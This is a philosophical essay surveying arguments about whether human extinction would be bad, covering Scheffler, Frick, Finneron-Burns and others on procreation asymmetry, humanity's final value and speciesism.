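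These look like partial reasons. A couple who badly wanted children and couldn't have them have lost something, even if a stranger need not think the world any worse for it. Masons who have half built a cathedral have a similar interest in other masons coming after them. Lenman thought such reasons could be outweighed, and that it is wrong to bring many people into the world who we know will suffer. Viktor turned an ordinary wish for successors into a wish for humanity to survive in hopeless pain, which those successors could not thank him for.

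### What people notice when nobody dies

Hiller wants philosophers to rely less on guesswork and more on social science. The closest experiments are by Schubert and colleagues, who questioned 2,507 people in three samples: the British public, the American public and British students. Their sterility version is nearly the same as Scheffler's story, yet even with no deaths to distract them, fewer than half of the British and American participants thought the step to total extinction was the greater one. If the existence of future strangers matters to us as much as Scheffler believes, we might have expected more participants to think so.

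He could reply that the participants were judging a short description from outside, whereas he was asking what it would be like to live in such a world. He also thinks that people take the future so much for granted that they overlook their dependence on it. The experiments give this some support, since reminding participants that humanity could have a long future roughly doubled the share in both countries, even though the story still included the deaths. People may neglect later generations partly because they concentrate on the victims, but it seems they also neglect them because later generations don't come to mind.

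Schubert and colleagues found that people did judge extinction uniquely bad in a further version where it meant losing a utopian future. People seem to care what kind of future humanity would have, and not only whether it has one. In a preliminary study by the same researchers, most people thought extinction in general would be very bad and wanted governments to invest in preventing it.

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication by 2026. Coleman and colleagues asked in their survey whether extinction would be bad, not whether the last step towards it is the greater one.

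People's behaviour gives mixed evidence. Hiller doubts that we would be so reckless with the climate if we expected to suffer most of the harm ourselves, and economists generally find that people heavily discount benefits to later generations. But psychologists have described a concern for the next generations, which they call generativity, that grows in later life. Hiller also concedes that what people buy may be a poor guide to what they would value on reflection.

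### Could the last people live well?

In *Doomsday Needn’t Be So Bad*, Timmerman asks how people *ought* to react, whereas the dispute so far has been about how they *would*. He imagines Alice, who is carving an ice sculpture for a one-night exhibition. It will melt by dawn, and the organisers have banned photographs, so only the guests will ever see it. Halfway through, Alice learns that humanity has become infertile. The guests will still admire the sculpture just as much. On Scheffler's view, she might nevertheless think less of her work because the tradition of sculpture will end. Timmerman thinks this would be a mistake, and for a sculpture like Alice's it is hard to see what the guests or the artist have lost.

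The cancer researcher has clearly lost something, but her life as a whole need not be worse than she expected. Suppose she reasonably expected it to have a total value of *n*. Infertility makes her research less valuable, but if she takes up new projects that bring the total back to *n* or more, they compensate her for the loss. Timmerman thinks most people could find such projects if society held together and they had many years left to live.

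Timmerman has several grounds for optimism. Most jobs already serve living people, and infertility would create new work for therapists and others. People could drive inefficient cars and build golf courses that use a lot of water without feeling guilty, because they would no longer have to save resources for posterity. Above all, people could still fight global poverty, and he claims that someone with even a moderate income to spare could save hundreds of lives.

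The golf course example depends on the stipulation that all sentient life ends with the last human, since otherwise the courses would harm the surviving animals. The poverty example is stronger, but it has an odd consequence. The researcher could leave her laboratory to fight poverty today. If doing so would make her life more valuable, infertility only pushes her into a choice she could have made anyway.

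Timmerman accepts this kind of result. He describes a family who prepare for years to visit the Louvre, only for it to burn down the night before. They have a better holiday than the one they had planned, although they could have chosen it all along. His argument shows that the last people's lives could be as good as they had expected. Those lives might still have been better with a human future, and there would be fewer people to help as the population shrank.

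Timmerman also thinks the last people would have reason to lament humanity's end even if nobody's life went worse, because the world would contain far less good than they had been entitled to expect. Suppose astronomers are confident that intelligent beings will soon appear on a distant planet and flourish there for hundreds of millions of years. Then they discover that a black hole will destroy the planet first. It seems right to be sorry, though no existing person loses anything. This reason for regret is impartial, and the example involves no humans. Someone who would grieve as much for that planet as for our own future cares about good lives wherever they occur, but has not shown any particular concern for the human species.

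Timmerman adds, as a partial reason, that people build their lives around things they reasonably expect. Would-be parents may have chosen their jobs, homes and partners with children in mind, and a paediatrician may hardly be able to imagine another career. They would be right to mourn the loss of what they had expected, even if they later found something just as good.

### A Ponzi scheme of generations

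Johnston worries about what would follow if the value of our lives depended on later generations. Humanity's mere survival would not be enough for him. If our descendants ended up as placid food for aliens, he would find that at least as demoralising as having no descendants. So the claim should be that human lives are worthwhile only if worthwhile human lives follow them.

But humanity will end some day. The last generation will have nobody after it, so by this rule its members' lives will not be worthwhile. The generation before it will then have no worthwhile lives after it, so its members' lives will not be worthwhile either, and so on back to the first human beings. Unless humanity lasts for ever, nobody's life has ever been worthwhile. Johnston compares this with a Ponzi scheme, a fraud in which earlier investors are paid with later investors' money, and which collapses when no new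 investors join.

The reasoning is valid, so anyone who thinks that some lives have been worthwhile must reject the rule. Johnston rejects it because ordinary joys, such as a meal, a conversation or a piece of music, don't need later generations to make them worth having. Scheffler came close to endorsing the rule when he wrote that we need a human future for "the very idea that things matter" to stay secure. But his conjecture doesn't require anything so strong, because it covers many activities, not all, and he made an exception for the relief of pain.

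Cancer research needs future patients to help, but a patient's recovery is good whether or not there will be any patients after her. So the value of one generation's work can depend on the next generation without depending on every generation after that. The last generation would lose only what a human future adds to people's lives.

This may also explain why people can accept that humanity will eventually die out. Scheffler mentions the boy in Woody Allen's film *Annie Hall* who refuses to do his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. Scheffler suspects that we stay calm about such things because we cannot fully grasp billions of years. A simpler explanation is that most projects need far less time than that to achieve their aims. A researcher may need fifty years, and an ambitious novelist a few centuries.

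### Whether needing future people is selfish

Susan Wolf and Harry Frankfurt, who commented on the lectures, objected to Scheffler's claim that his stories reveal the limits of our egoism. They argued that if we need future people to keep finding our own lives worthwhile, we have a self-regarding reason to want those people to exist. According to Johnston, Scheffler replied that little depended on the word "egoism". Johnston agrees that we would still be surprisingly vulnerable to the fate of strangers, but he also thinks that something can be necessary for everything we care about without mattering more to us than those things do. The Big Bang, for example, was necessary for our children to exist, but it doesn't matter more to us than they do.

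Scheffler had anticipated part of this in the lectures. A lack of oxygen would only *cause* us to stop valuing things, by killing us, whereas the absence of future people would strike us as a *reason* to stop. The researcher would lose heart because her work was for patients, and there would be none. She doesn't want them to exist so that she can feel useful, just as Parfit's carpenter doesn't make her table for the happiness it brings her.

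Hiller is less reassured. He recalls a story in which Abraham Lincoln rescued some struggling pigs and then said he had done it only for his own peace of mind. The philosopher Joel Feinberg objected that the pigs would not have disturbed Lincoln's peace of mind if he hadn't cared about them. Hiller replies that if Lincoln would happily have taken a pill to stop caring, it is doubtful whether he really valued the pigs.

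We can ask the same question about future people, with Scheffler's drug in place of the pill. Suppose someone can choose between restoring births and taking a drag-free substitute, a drug that lets her *believe* in a human future. If she thinks the two equally good, she wants the comfort of the belief. If she insists on the births, because with the drug no patients would be cured and no pupils taught, then her concern isn't selfish, even though her own work depends on it. The test is fair only if she can choose the births. If nothing could be done, even a perfectly unselfish person might take the drug to ease her distress.

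Her reasons may still be partial, because they come from her own projects and someone without those projects would not share them. Scheffler suspected that if a new species of non-human persons suddenly replaced us, we would find some consolation in it but would not think it as good as human survival, partly because the new species would not give us the same personal link with the future. Wanting that link is understandable, and it needn't involve any belief that humans are better than the newcomers.

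Reasons of this kind also cover only a limited period. Johnston points out that self-regarding reasons may require humanity to last only a few generations beyond one's own death. Reasons based on unselfish projects often end too, though later. By the year 5000, the researcher's cure will have served its purpose or been forgotten. If she would still be sorry to learn that humanity was going to die out then, her regret must have some other source. Hiller notes that Scheffler himself later appealed to a love of humanity as a whole.

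## Whether humanity has value apart from the people in it

If the cancer researcher would be sorry to learn that humanity would die out in the year 5000, she may be thinking of the people who would have lived in 5001. If their lives would have been good, that looks like a reason to want them to exist, and it doesn't depend on who she is or what she has devoted herself to.

### Counting good lives

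Total utilitarians quantify this thought by giving each life a number for how well it goes as a whole, positive if it is worth living and negative if it would be better not lived. They prefer the outcome with the highest sum, so every life worth living adds value, however many people there already are. Since there could be vastly more people in the future than there are today, most of the loss from extinction would be the value of lives that never begin. This is how classical utilitarians reach their verdict on Parfit's two wars.

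Total utilitarianism adds up the value of lives regardless of species. If a trillion human lives worth 50 each were replaced by a trillion lives of intelligent octopuses, also worth 50 each, the total would stay the same. If the octopuses were slightly happier than humans, a consistent total utilitarian would have to prefer them. Derek Shiller has drawn a conclusion of this kind about artificial minds.

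The case also requires the future to be good. In his last years, Parfit wrote only that our descendants might make it very good. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, points out that the usual version of the argument leaves out other animals. Populations of land vertebrates shrank by an average of 28% in about forty years, largely because of humans. If the lives of wild animals are usually worth living, even barely, then a huge number of animals might outweigh a smaller number of contented people.

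Parfit called a result of this form the repugnant conclusion. For any population of excellent lives, total utilitarians must consider some larger population better, even though every life in it is barely worth living. The example usually involves people, but it might use voles and sparrows instead. Mogensen does not claim that total welfare would actually be higher without humans. Wild animals may suffer more than they enjoy, and in roughly a billion years, when the brightening Sun threatens all life on Earth, only beings with advanced technology could save any of them.

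Some philosophers avoid the repugnant conclusion by subtracting a fixed amount, the critical level, from the value of each life before adding up the total. If the level is 10, a life worth 50 adds 40, but a life worth 4 takes away 6. Most animals would then make the world worse by existing, even if their lives were pleasant on balance, and our destruction of wildlife would hardly count against us. A human future made up mostly of short or meagre lives could also make the world worse.

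Others compare average wellbeing instead of total wellbeing. On this view, whether humanity should continue depends partly on how well the dinosaurs lived, and on how well any beings on distant planets are living now. If most of those lives are bad, adding human lives that are bad, but less so, raises the average. In one of Parfit's examples, sadistic tyrants make almost everyone's life worse than not existing, and would make the victims' children suffer slightly less. Averaging implies that it would be better if the victims had children, a conclusion hardly any specialist accepts.

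Equality can be a reason against survival too. Suppose we measure inequality by adding up the gaps between every pair of people. Two people with lives worth 10 and 20 have a gap of 10 between them. One person at 10 and 999 people at 20 have gaps that add up to 9,990, so almost every birth increases inequality. The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, adjusts for the population's size and average. It is about 0.0005 for the larger group and 0.17 for the smaller one, which means the larger group is far more equal. An egalitarian therefore has to choose a measure before she can say whether equality is a reason to end births.

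### If happy lives add nothing

Many people would reject the argument's first step. A couple who know that any child of theirs would be in constant pain have a strong reason not to have one, but hardly anyone thinks a couple make the world worse by not having a child they know would be happy. Philosophers call this pair of judgements the *procreation asymmetry*. If it is right, the happiness of people who might be born gives us no reason to keep the species going.

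It may even seem to favour extinction. Among billions of future people, some are bound to be miserable. Their misery would count against creating them, and everyone else's happiness would count for nothing. Mogensen shows that this inference fails, using an argument that the philosopher John Broome originally directed against the asymmetry itself. Consider two people, Afryea and Beom-seok, and the value of their lives in five possible outcomes:

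| Outcome | Afryea | Beom-seok |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | never exists |
| B | 5 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 4 |
| D | 6 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 5 |

According to the asymmetry, adding Beom-seok with a life worth living makes things neither better nor worse, so B is not worse than A. C is better than B, because the same two people exist in both, but in C they are equally well off and their total well-being is higher. C is therefore not worse than A either. Yet C differs from A only in that Afryea is worse off and Beom-seok exists, so adding his supposedly neutral life has somehow offset her loss. In the same way, many good lives might offset the badness of a few miserable ones, so people who accept the asymmetry need not want humanity to end.

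Neutral lives can also absorb good things. E is not better than A, because it only adds a life worth living. E is better than D, so D cannot be better than A, even though Afryea is better off in D than in A. Anyone who accepts the asymmetry but finds some other value in human survival has to worry that billions of neutral lives will absorb that value too.

The same reasoning weakens Benatar's argument that coming into existence is always a harm. He concedes that a life with a little pleasure and no pain would be no worse than never existing. Most of us would prefer a life worth 5 in one period and −1 in the next to a painless life of mild pleasure, worth 1 in each period. If the life with some pain is better than the painless one, it can't be worse than never existing. Benatar could avoid this conclusion only by denying that a small pain is ever worth bearing for a much greater pleasure at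 another time.

### Frick's argument

Johann Frick, in *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017), looked for a reason to preserve humanity that does not depend on the value of creating happy people. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Humanity has final value, so it is valuable for its own sake.
2. The appropriate response to something with final value includes caring whether it goes on existing and being disposed to preserve it.
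3. Therefore we have reason to ensure that humanity survives.

Frick bases the first premise on humans' ability to use complex language, reason, respond to moral considerations, make art, pursue science and have a sense of their own history. He compares humanity with wonders of nature, great works of art and whole cultures. Someone who agreed that the Grand Canyon was magnificent but didn't mind if it was filled with rubble would not really have grasped its value. He thinks the same is true of someone who admires humanity but doesn't care whether it dies out.

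The second premise has a precedent in what the philosopher G. A. Cohen called conservatism with a small "c". On this view, someone who values a particular thing wants to keep it, even if she could exchange it for something somewhat better. Cohen distinguished valuing a thing for its relation to you, as with a grandfather's worn-out watch, from valuing it for what it is. Frick needs us to value humanity for what it is. If Frick is right, an alien with no human friends would have a reason to save us, whereas nobody outside the family needs to care about the watch.

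Preserving something is different from multiplying it. We can want the Great Sphinx of Giza to last without wanting more sphinxes. This distinction gives Frick an attractive explanation of why people hope humanity will last a very long time but do not want the Earth to be as crowded as possible. Total utilitarians have no such explanation, because on their view a good life adds the same amount to the total no matter when someone lives it.

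On Frick's view, we have reason to help humanity flourish, not merely to keep it going in any condition. If our descendants' lives would not be worth living, that would outweigh or cancel this reason. Frick's view therefore does not support Viktor's wish for humans to survive even in hopeless pain.

At the end of the paper, Frick asks what it would take for humanity to survive. He imagines separate generations of humans, each starting from nothing and unaware that any came before it. He thinks much of what we mean by "humanity" would be lost, even though the species would survive.

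The people in this story could be as happy as we are, and they would have nearly all the abilities on Frick's list. They could talk, reason and sing. But they would have no connection with earlier people. So he seems to value a shared history as well as a set of abilities, which makes humanity more like a culture than a species of beetle. This is plausible, but it means that *Homo sapiens* could survive for ever without preserving everything he thinks valuable about us.

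### Scheffler's later reasons

In *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018), Scheffler gave several reasons for caring about people who will come after us, most of which depend on attachments we already have. We love humanity, so we want it to do well. We have an interest in a human future, because much of what we do would lose its point without one. Valuing music or science partly means wanting it to continue, which requires people to carry it on. There is also a kind of reciprocity between generations, since later people need us in order to exist and we need them for our activities to keep their value.

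A person who loved no human being and valued nothing that humans do would have none of these reasons. People who do have them care about different things. Cellists of another species might satisfy Marta's love of Bach, but they could not so easily satisfy a love of humanity.

Scheffler also thought that the value of humanity itself gives us an "attachment-independent" reason to try to keep the chain of generations going indefinitely, under conditions in which people can flourish. Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, groups this claim with Frick's, because both philosophers think that humanity's existence has value beyond the welfare of the people in it.

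Fanciullo adds a proposal by Patrick Kaczmarek and Simon Beard about what we owe to past generations. Many people have made grave sacrifices for posterity, and Kaczmarek and Beard argue that we wrong them if we let humanity die out, because their sacrifices will not have been worthwhile unless later generations exist and have lives worth living. This might explain why we should not carelessly waste what others suffered to give us. But a woman who went hungry so that her children could eat achieved something even if she has no descendants in the year 5000, so the debt to such people would not obviously require humanity to go on indefinitely.

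### What the value belongs to

Frick's argument depends on there being something that has this value, and in *‘Humanity’* the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns argues that it is surprisingly hard to say what that is. She tests the dictionary definition of humanity, all living human beings, on three futures. In the first, a catastrophe leaves a few survivors who can feed themselves and have children but never rebuild their numbers. In the second, a virus destroys everyone's ability to reason, ending complex language, art and science. In the third, everyone leads a wretched life under a world dictatorship or in a ruined climate.

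Human beings exist in all three futures, but she thinks humanity has ended in each. The virus seems her best example, because creatures with human bodies but no power of reason would have lost nearly everything Frick admires. The wretched future is less convincing, because people living under a cruel dictatorship are still part of humanity. It is more natural to say that humanity has survived in a terrible condition and that its survival is no longer worth wanting. Frick can say this without making happiness part of the definition.

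Finneron-Burns also questions Frick's remark that one can cherish a thing without wanting more instances of it. If he means individual humans, we could honour the value of everyone alive and still let the species die out by having no children, though Frick has told her he doesn't intend this. If he means humanity as a whole, there is only ever one instance, and he needs to explain how it can continue without new people, since humans, unlike the Sphinx, die.

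She herself suggests a better comparison, to preserving a forest, which largely answers the objection. Preserving a forest requires planting new trees as the old ones die, but it doesn't require planting more forests or packing the trees more tightly. An orchestra can likewise last for two centuries without growing. Frick can say that we should replace the people who die, in sufficient numbers for humanity to flourish. Nobody can say exactly how many people that takes, but foresters can preserve a forest without knowing exactly how many trees make one.

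It is harder to explain why the members must be human. If humanity's value lies in reason, art and flourishing, beings with other bodies might have all of these. Finneron-Burns defines humanity as human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing. She suggests explaining why the bodies matter by appealing to Williams's notion of importance to us, since we feel a kinship with our own kind. That may well be right, but it is not an impartial reason, and the visitor from another planet would not share it. The impartial part of Frick's case seems to support the survival of certain abilities and a certain history, while the wish that humans should have them comes from attachment.

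### Whether the value is great enough

Humanity may not be the right sort of thing to cherish. Cohen thought unjust institutions were worth preserving only if they were valuable on the whole, not merely because they had some valuable features. Mogensen cites the philosopher Robert Nozick, who wrote in 1989 that the end of humankind would no longer be a special tragedy, because the species had lost its worthy status through the Holocaust. But particular human beings committed the murders, not the species, and their victims and the people who risked their lives to hide them also belonged to humanity.

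Mogensen's own worry is about other species. Over the past 500 years, humans have driven mammals, birds, reptiles and amphibians to extinction at least as fast as in the five previous mass extinctions. If species and ecosystems also have final value, anyone who accepts Frick's second premise has reason to protect them from us. The natural conclusion is that humans should stop destroying them. The argument would support human extinction only if we could not stop and what we destroyed were worth more than we are.

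Fanciullo's objection applies even if humanity, like the Grand Canyon, has value of its own. Suppose a future population of a million people is split evenly between lives just worth living (+1) and lives just not worth living (−1). Their welfare adds up to zero, so if humanity's existence has any value of its own, that future is better than extinction. If the good lives then became bad one at a time, each change would lower the total by 2. If humanity's existence is worth 1,000 points, survival would be better than extinction through the 499th change, equal to it at the 500th, and worse from the 501st.

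Fanciullo thinks it would be arbitrary to choose 1,000 rather than 10 or 100,000. A defender could say that humanity has its special value only when total welfare is not negative, but then that value would make a difference only when survival and extinction were otherwise exactly equal. She could instead say that neither outcome is better but that they are not exactly equal either, as one might say of Einstein's genius and Bach's. There would still have to be a point at which survival became definitely worse than extinction, and she would have no principled way to locate it.

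A similar complaint could be made about almost any view on which two things matter. Most people think that a medieval cathedral is worth some inconvenience to traffic, but not a thousand lives. They can't say how many hours of delay would justify knocking it down, but this doesn't show that the cathedral has no value. Fanciullo's argument is more troubling for someone who wants to rely on humanity's final value in close cases, because those are the cases where the size of that value would matter.

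Neutral lives remain a problem. Frick hoped to give people who accept the procreation asymmetry a reason to want humanity to continue, but the new lives might cancel out the value of humanity's survival, just as Beom-seok's life cancelled out Afryea's gain. Mogensen concludes that the case for preserving humanity is weaker than its defenders suppose.

Frick could make a weaker claim, since Cohen's conservatism is about how to respond to valuable things and need not also be about which complete history of the world is best. A man may have good reason to keep his dead friend's letters even if keeping them makes the world as a whole no better. But Frick could then no longer say, on these grounds alone, that the world would be worse without us.

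### A shared interest or a duty

Even if humanity is worth preserving, people may have no duty to preserve it. In *On the survival of mankind*, Narveson (1983) regarded survival as a shared interest, not a moral requirement. On the contractualist and libertarian views he considered, duties rest on agreements or rights, and people who don't exist can neither make agreements nor hold rights. The species continues because enough people choose to have children and want there to be a future. Narveson therefore rejected any programme of forced breeding or genetic selection for the good of the species.

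Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, reached a related conclusion from another form of contractualism. She considered four reasons extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and involve psychological traumas. She argued that a contractualist can accept only the last two. By that standard, people would do nothing wrong if they all freely stopped having children and nobody suffered for it.

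This conflicts less with Frick's conclusion than it might appear to. Frick says we have a *reason* to preserve humanity, and people have reasons to do many things that nobody may force them to do. One can think the human species is as precious as any cathedral and still think no woman is obliged to have a child to preserve it.

Frick and Narveson disagree about a person who doesn't care whether there are humans in a thousand years. For Narveson, survival is only a shared interest, and this person doesn't share it, as some people don't share an interest in football. If everyone lost the interest, there would be nothing to regret. For Frick, such a person has failed to appreciate something valuable. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, distinguishes "equivalence views", on which nothing is wrong with extinction beyond what is wrong with the way it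 happens, from "further-loss views", on which extinction also involves a further loss. Finneron-Burns's contractualism is closest to an equivalence view, and Frick holds a further-loss view.

### New York and Swindon

Handfield doubts that it is good in itself for a species to last longer. He compares two complete histories of humanity. In one, about as many people as live in New York City are alive at any time, and the species soon dies out. In the other, the population never exceeds that of the English town of Swindon, but the species lasts far longer. Every person in one history has a counterpart in the other whose life is neither better nor worse, and neither history ends in horror. The histories differ only in how spread out the lives are over time, and Handfield sees no reason to prefer either.

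Lenman admits that we may feel differently about a single person. Mozart and Haydn produced comparable bodies of work, but Mozart died young and Haydn lived much longer. Other things being equal, Haydn's life looks like the better one to have. But a person's life has a natural shape, with a childhood and an old age, and the history of a species does not. If humans last for countless millennia, we are living in the childhood of the species, and if they vanish tomorrow, we are living in its old age, but today would be the same in either case.

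Frick uses a very similar comparison to support the opposite conclusion. He argues that if only the number of happy people mattered, it would be no worse for many trillions of them to exist at once and then die out than for the same number to live over successive generations. He expects readers to find this hard to accept, but Handfield accepts it calmly. Examples like these will not persuade anyone who doesn't already share the intuition.

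Part of the disagreement may come from what we imagine happening in that time. In the Swindon history, a style of music could pass through four hundred generations, each adding to it or rebelling against it, which couldn't happen in a short history. Handfield would reply that if this makes people's lives better, he has already allowed for it by stipulating that the lives are equally good. But Frick's example of generations that start from nothing suggests that he values the connection between lives and not only what each person gets out of it.

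A better reply doesn't require longevity to have value. Handfield himself notes that Cohen's conservatism doesn't especially favor things that last. The last New Yorkers belong to something valuable that is about to end, and they may be able to save it. That gives them a reason to try, even though someone comparing the two complete histories from outside may have no reason to choose between them. Similarly, a person holding a bowl has a reason not to drop it, even though it may not matter whether a potter makes one bowl that lasts ten years or two that last five. Handfield doesn't try to refute this kind of conservatism. He says only that other considerations can outweigh it, and Frick would agree.

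Handfield also tests this on works of art. Suppose a meteorite will wipe out humanity, but the paintings in the Uffizi Gallery in Florence could survive for some time afterwards if one person first received a painful kick in the shins. He finds it very hard to believe that their survival would be worth the kick. Most people will probably agree, but the paintings would have nobody to look at them, whereas humanity includes people who can appreciate what it does. The example shows that a thing's mere survival may be worth little without anyone to enjoy it, not that the survival of the people who enjoy it is worth little.

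A longer history could be a worse one if excellence is what matters. Mogensen suggests that Francis Ford Coppola's career as a film director might have been a greater achievement if he had retired after *Apocalypse Now*. Similarly, if humanity had already produced its greatest art and science, someone who judged the species by its average level of achievement might want it to end before lesser work lowered that average.

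Probably nobody should want humanity to die out before centuries of mediocrity just so that it can be remembered at its best. The people of those centuries might have perfectly good lives, and preferring that they never exist comes close to caring more about the species' image than about anyone's good. Much the same concern could lead one species narcissist to want humanity to die out and another to want it to live forever.

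### Bennett's preference

In *On maximizing happiness*, Bennett (1978) argued that it is wrong to create someone who will be miserable because an actual person will then suffer, and he put this in the same category as making a happy person miserable. If we decline to create a happy person, there is no such victim. Bennett therefore couldn't explain why humanity should continue by appealing to the happiness of people who might never exist.

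He still wanted humanity to continue, but he admitted that this was a strong personal preference and that he had no principle to support it.

Bennett's wish for humanity to survive has no principle behind it, which philosophers may find unsatisfying, but people have many strong preferences of this kind. A man can want his town's football club to survive without believing that the world needs it or that supporters of other clubs ought to agree. If he only hopes it survives, and spends only his own time and money on it, he owes nobody a justification. Bennett also doesn't exaggerate humanity's importance, since he does not say that the universe would be worse off without us.

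A wish can be bad even if it is harmless. Viktor never acts on his, and we would think badly of it even if we were certain that he never would. It is bad because he would want humanity to continue whatever life was like for the people involved. Someone who shared Bennett's preference could avoid this fault by giving up the wish if the adventure became a misery for the people in it. Bennett's own account of why it is wrong to create miserable people gives him a reason to do so.

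A wish about the whole species can also hardly avoid imposing on someone. Humanity continues only if new people are born, and they cannot agree to that beforehand. Somebody has to bear and raise them, and other animals will have less room. If Ana gives part of her pension to astronomers who look for dangerous asteroids, it is enough for her to say that she would like there to be people in the year 5000. If she tells her granddaughter to have children for the sake of the species, or votes to move money from hospitals to the distant future, the people affected can fairly ask for a better reason.

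## Whether loyalty to one's own species is a prejudice

Suppose Ana's granddaughter asks why there should be humans in the year 5000 rather than another, equally happy species. Ana might answer, "Because they'd be our own." People often act on this kind of loyalty when they support the local football club or save their own children from drowning first, without thinking that their club or their children are better than anyone else's. But people have also used "he's one of us" to justify keeping others out of jobs, schools and polling stations, and some philosophers think Ana's answer is no better a reason.

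### Singer's comparison with racism

Peter Singer made the charge of speciesism famous in *Animal Liberation* (1975). He argued that racists and sexists discount people's interests because of their group, and that most of us do the same to animals. He held that equally severe pain is equally bad whether a pig or a human feels it.

In the 1790s the philosopher Thomas Taylor mocked Mary Wollstonecraft's defence of women's rights by arguing that her reasoning would give rights to animals too. Singer took that argument seriously, but he did not want everyone to treat pigs and people identically. He argued that because a dog can suffer, its suffering should count as much as anyone else's, even though a right to vote would be useless to it.

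Singer also accepts that killing a human being is usually worse than killing a pig, because most humans are *persons*, beings who are aware of themselves and of having a future. Being human is neither necessary nor sufficient for being a person in this sense. According to a New York Review of Books essay on Singer's exchanges with his critics, the conclusion that has caused the most outrage is that newborn babies have no interest in not being killed, because they have no conception of their own future.

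Most of this debate is about farm animals and laboratory monkeys, but the beings that might one day replace humanity could be at least as clever as we are. That makes Ana's position harder to defend, because she can't appeal to human intelligence. Kagan (2016) argues in *What's wrong with speciesism?* that most people are not really speciesists but "modal personists", who give special weight to any being that is a person or could have been one. If he is right, most people would give an intelligent alien the same standing as a human, and preferring humans to such aliens would need some further reason.

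### Importance to us

In *The Human Prejudice*, Bernard Williams defended loyalty to humanity without claiming that humans have any special rank. Renaissance Christians, he says, generally believed that humans mattered to the universe because they mattered to God. Some thought humans magnificent. Luther thought them wretchedly fallen but still believed their fall was of the greatest importance.

Williams thought Bertrand Russell had kept part of this picture when he wrote mournfully about the tiny Earth in its vast and pitiless universe. The mathematician Frank Ramsey remarked that the size of the universe impressed him less than it did his friends. We can feel insignificant only in relation to some standard of significance. If the universe has no point of view, it has no such standard, so humans can be neither important nor unimportant to it.

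No one can therefore claim absolute importance, and Williams thought that people who favour humans don't need to. They need only say that humans are more important *to us*. This answers Benatar's accusation of arrogance well, but it doesn't answer Singer, because a racist could say just as modestly that white people are more important to him.

### Whether "it's a human being" is a reason

Williams argued that racism and loyalty to humans work differently. Few racists, he thought, have treated "he's black" as a sufficient reason for anything. They either discriminated without explanation or, when pressed for one, claimed that black people were less intelligent or less moral. People believed these false claims because they helped to keep the system going. By contrast, when we hear that there are human beings in a burning building, we send as much help as we can without asking what they are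 like. For us, "it's a human being" is already a reason and needs no further support.

It isn't clear that language, science and culture justify loyalty to our own species, even though no other animal has developed them to anything like the same extent. They seem to bear on whether we may eat pigs only if it is simply better for the world to contain culture than to contain whatever pigs do. Insects have diversified more than any other creatures, and we don't treat that as a reason to stop spraying them to protect our crops. Williams thought that "simply better" could only mean absolute importance again. He said the same about the abilities that make someone a person. If they count because we value them, then being human can count too, because we also value that.

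The bioethicist Julian Savulescu objected that the contrast with racism is an accident of history. Racists could stop talking about intelligence and say "he's white", and people who favour humans could start giving bad reasons, such as that only humans have souls. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, replies that Williams was describing how these attitudes have actually worked, and that Williams admitted the contrast doesn't prove the human preference innocent. Grau is right about this, but it means the contrast cannot do much to defend Ana, because a racist who gave up his false excuses but kept his preference would still be just as racist.

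It is also doubtful that pain and species membership are on the same footing. A baby in a burning building cares very much about being burnt but not about which species it belongs to. Its pain matters to it, whatever the rest of us value. Singer can use this to explain why suffering counts, but nobody can give a similar explanation of why being human counts.

People who favour humans are not necessarily prejudiced. Kagan argues that Singer fails to show that they are, and *Speciesism, Prejudice, and Epistemic Peer Disagreement* defends the same conclusion with a different argument, since many philosophers have found Kagan's unsatisfactory. Someone who has thought hard about Singer's argument and still believes that being human matters may be wrong without being prejudiced.

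Williams is too quick to suspect his critics of believing in a cosmic scale of importance. The teaching notes *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)* point out that the judgement that humans are *not* more important can also come from a human point of view. Singer does speak of "the point of view of the universe", a phrase he takes from Sidgwick, but The New York Review of Books explains that he means it as a metaphor for our ability to care equally about everyone who can suffer or be happy. Singer and Williams both argue from a human point of view, and they disagree about what humans should care about.

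### An observer who feels everything

Utilitarians sometimes explain impartial concern by imagining an Ideal Observer, who knows about all the suffering in the world and cares about all of it equally. Compared with this observer, we seem biased, because we care most about those who are near to us or like us. The observer's reactions are supposed to show us how to correct the bias.

One of Williams's two objections was that much of the suffering the observer sees comes from animals hurting other animals, so we would apparently have a reason to police nature, which he thought crazy. But Grau quotes the philosopher Jeff McMahan, who was inclined to conclude in 2010 that we have reason to want all carnivorous species to die out.

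Williams's other objection was that nobody takes the observer seriously enough. Feeling what every suffering creature feels, all at once, would be unendurable. Williams thought that anyone who really grasped this, and let it guide them, would destroy the planet if they could. He concluded that our inability to care equally about everything is a condition of staying sane rather than a bias.

Singer and Savulescu reply that the observer would also feel everybody's happiness, and that only an extreme pessimist would expect the suffering to outweigh it. Grau answers that an observer anything like us would be in such torment that the pleasures would be little consolation. He cites Dostoevsky's Alyosha Karamazov, who would not agree to make all of humanity happy if doing so required torturing one small child to death.

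Grau may be right about what the observer would feel, but little follows from that about what anyone should do. A nurse who felt all the pain in her hospital at once probably couldn't work. It would still make sense to treat the patients in the worst pain first, and she can identify them without feeling their pain. An impartial person needs to know about suffering and give it equal weight, but doesn't have to feel it.

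Williams also argues, more convincingly, that people who extend their sympathy to animals are using a capacity they already have as human beings, which is why we call them "humane". So loyalty to humanity need not conflict with concern for those outside it, since anyone proud of human kindness has a reason to extend it to animals.

### The benevolent aliens

No other species on Earth can argue with us, so the only question about other animals is how we should treat them. Williams thought this was another difference between loyalty to our species and racism, since a white man who thinks the only question about black people is how "we" should treat "them" is already prejudiced. The difference would disappear if we met creatures who could argue with us, and Williams ended his essay by imagining some.

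Hostile aliens are an easy case, because we may defend ourselves without debating anyone's rights. Bernard Williams found friendlier aliens a harder case. Suppose they are benevolent, reasonable and moderately good-looking, and have run peaceful societies for much longer than we have. They have learnt that too much pride in one's species or culture leads to instability. They therefore propose to painlessly remove our prejudices and as many of our cultural peculiarities as necessary.

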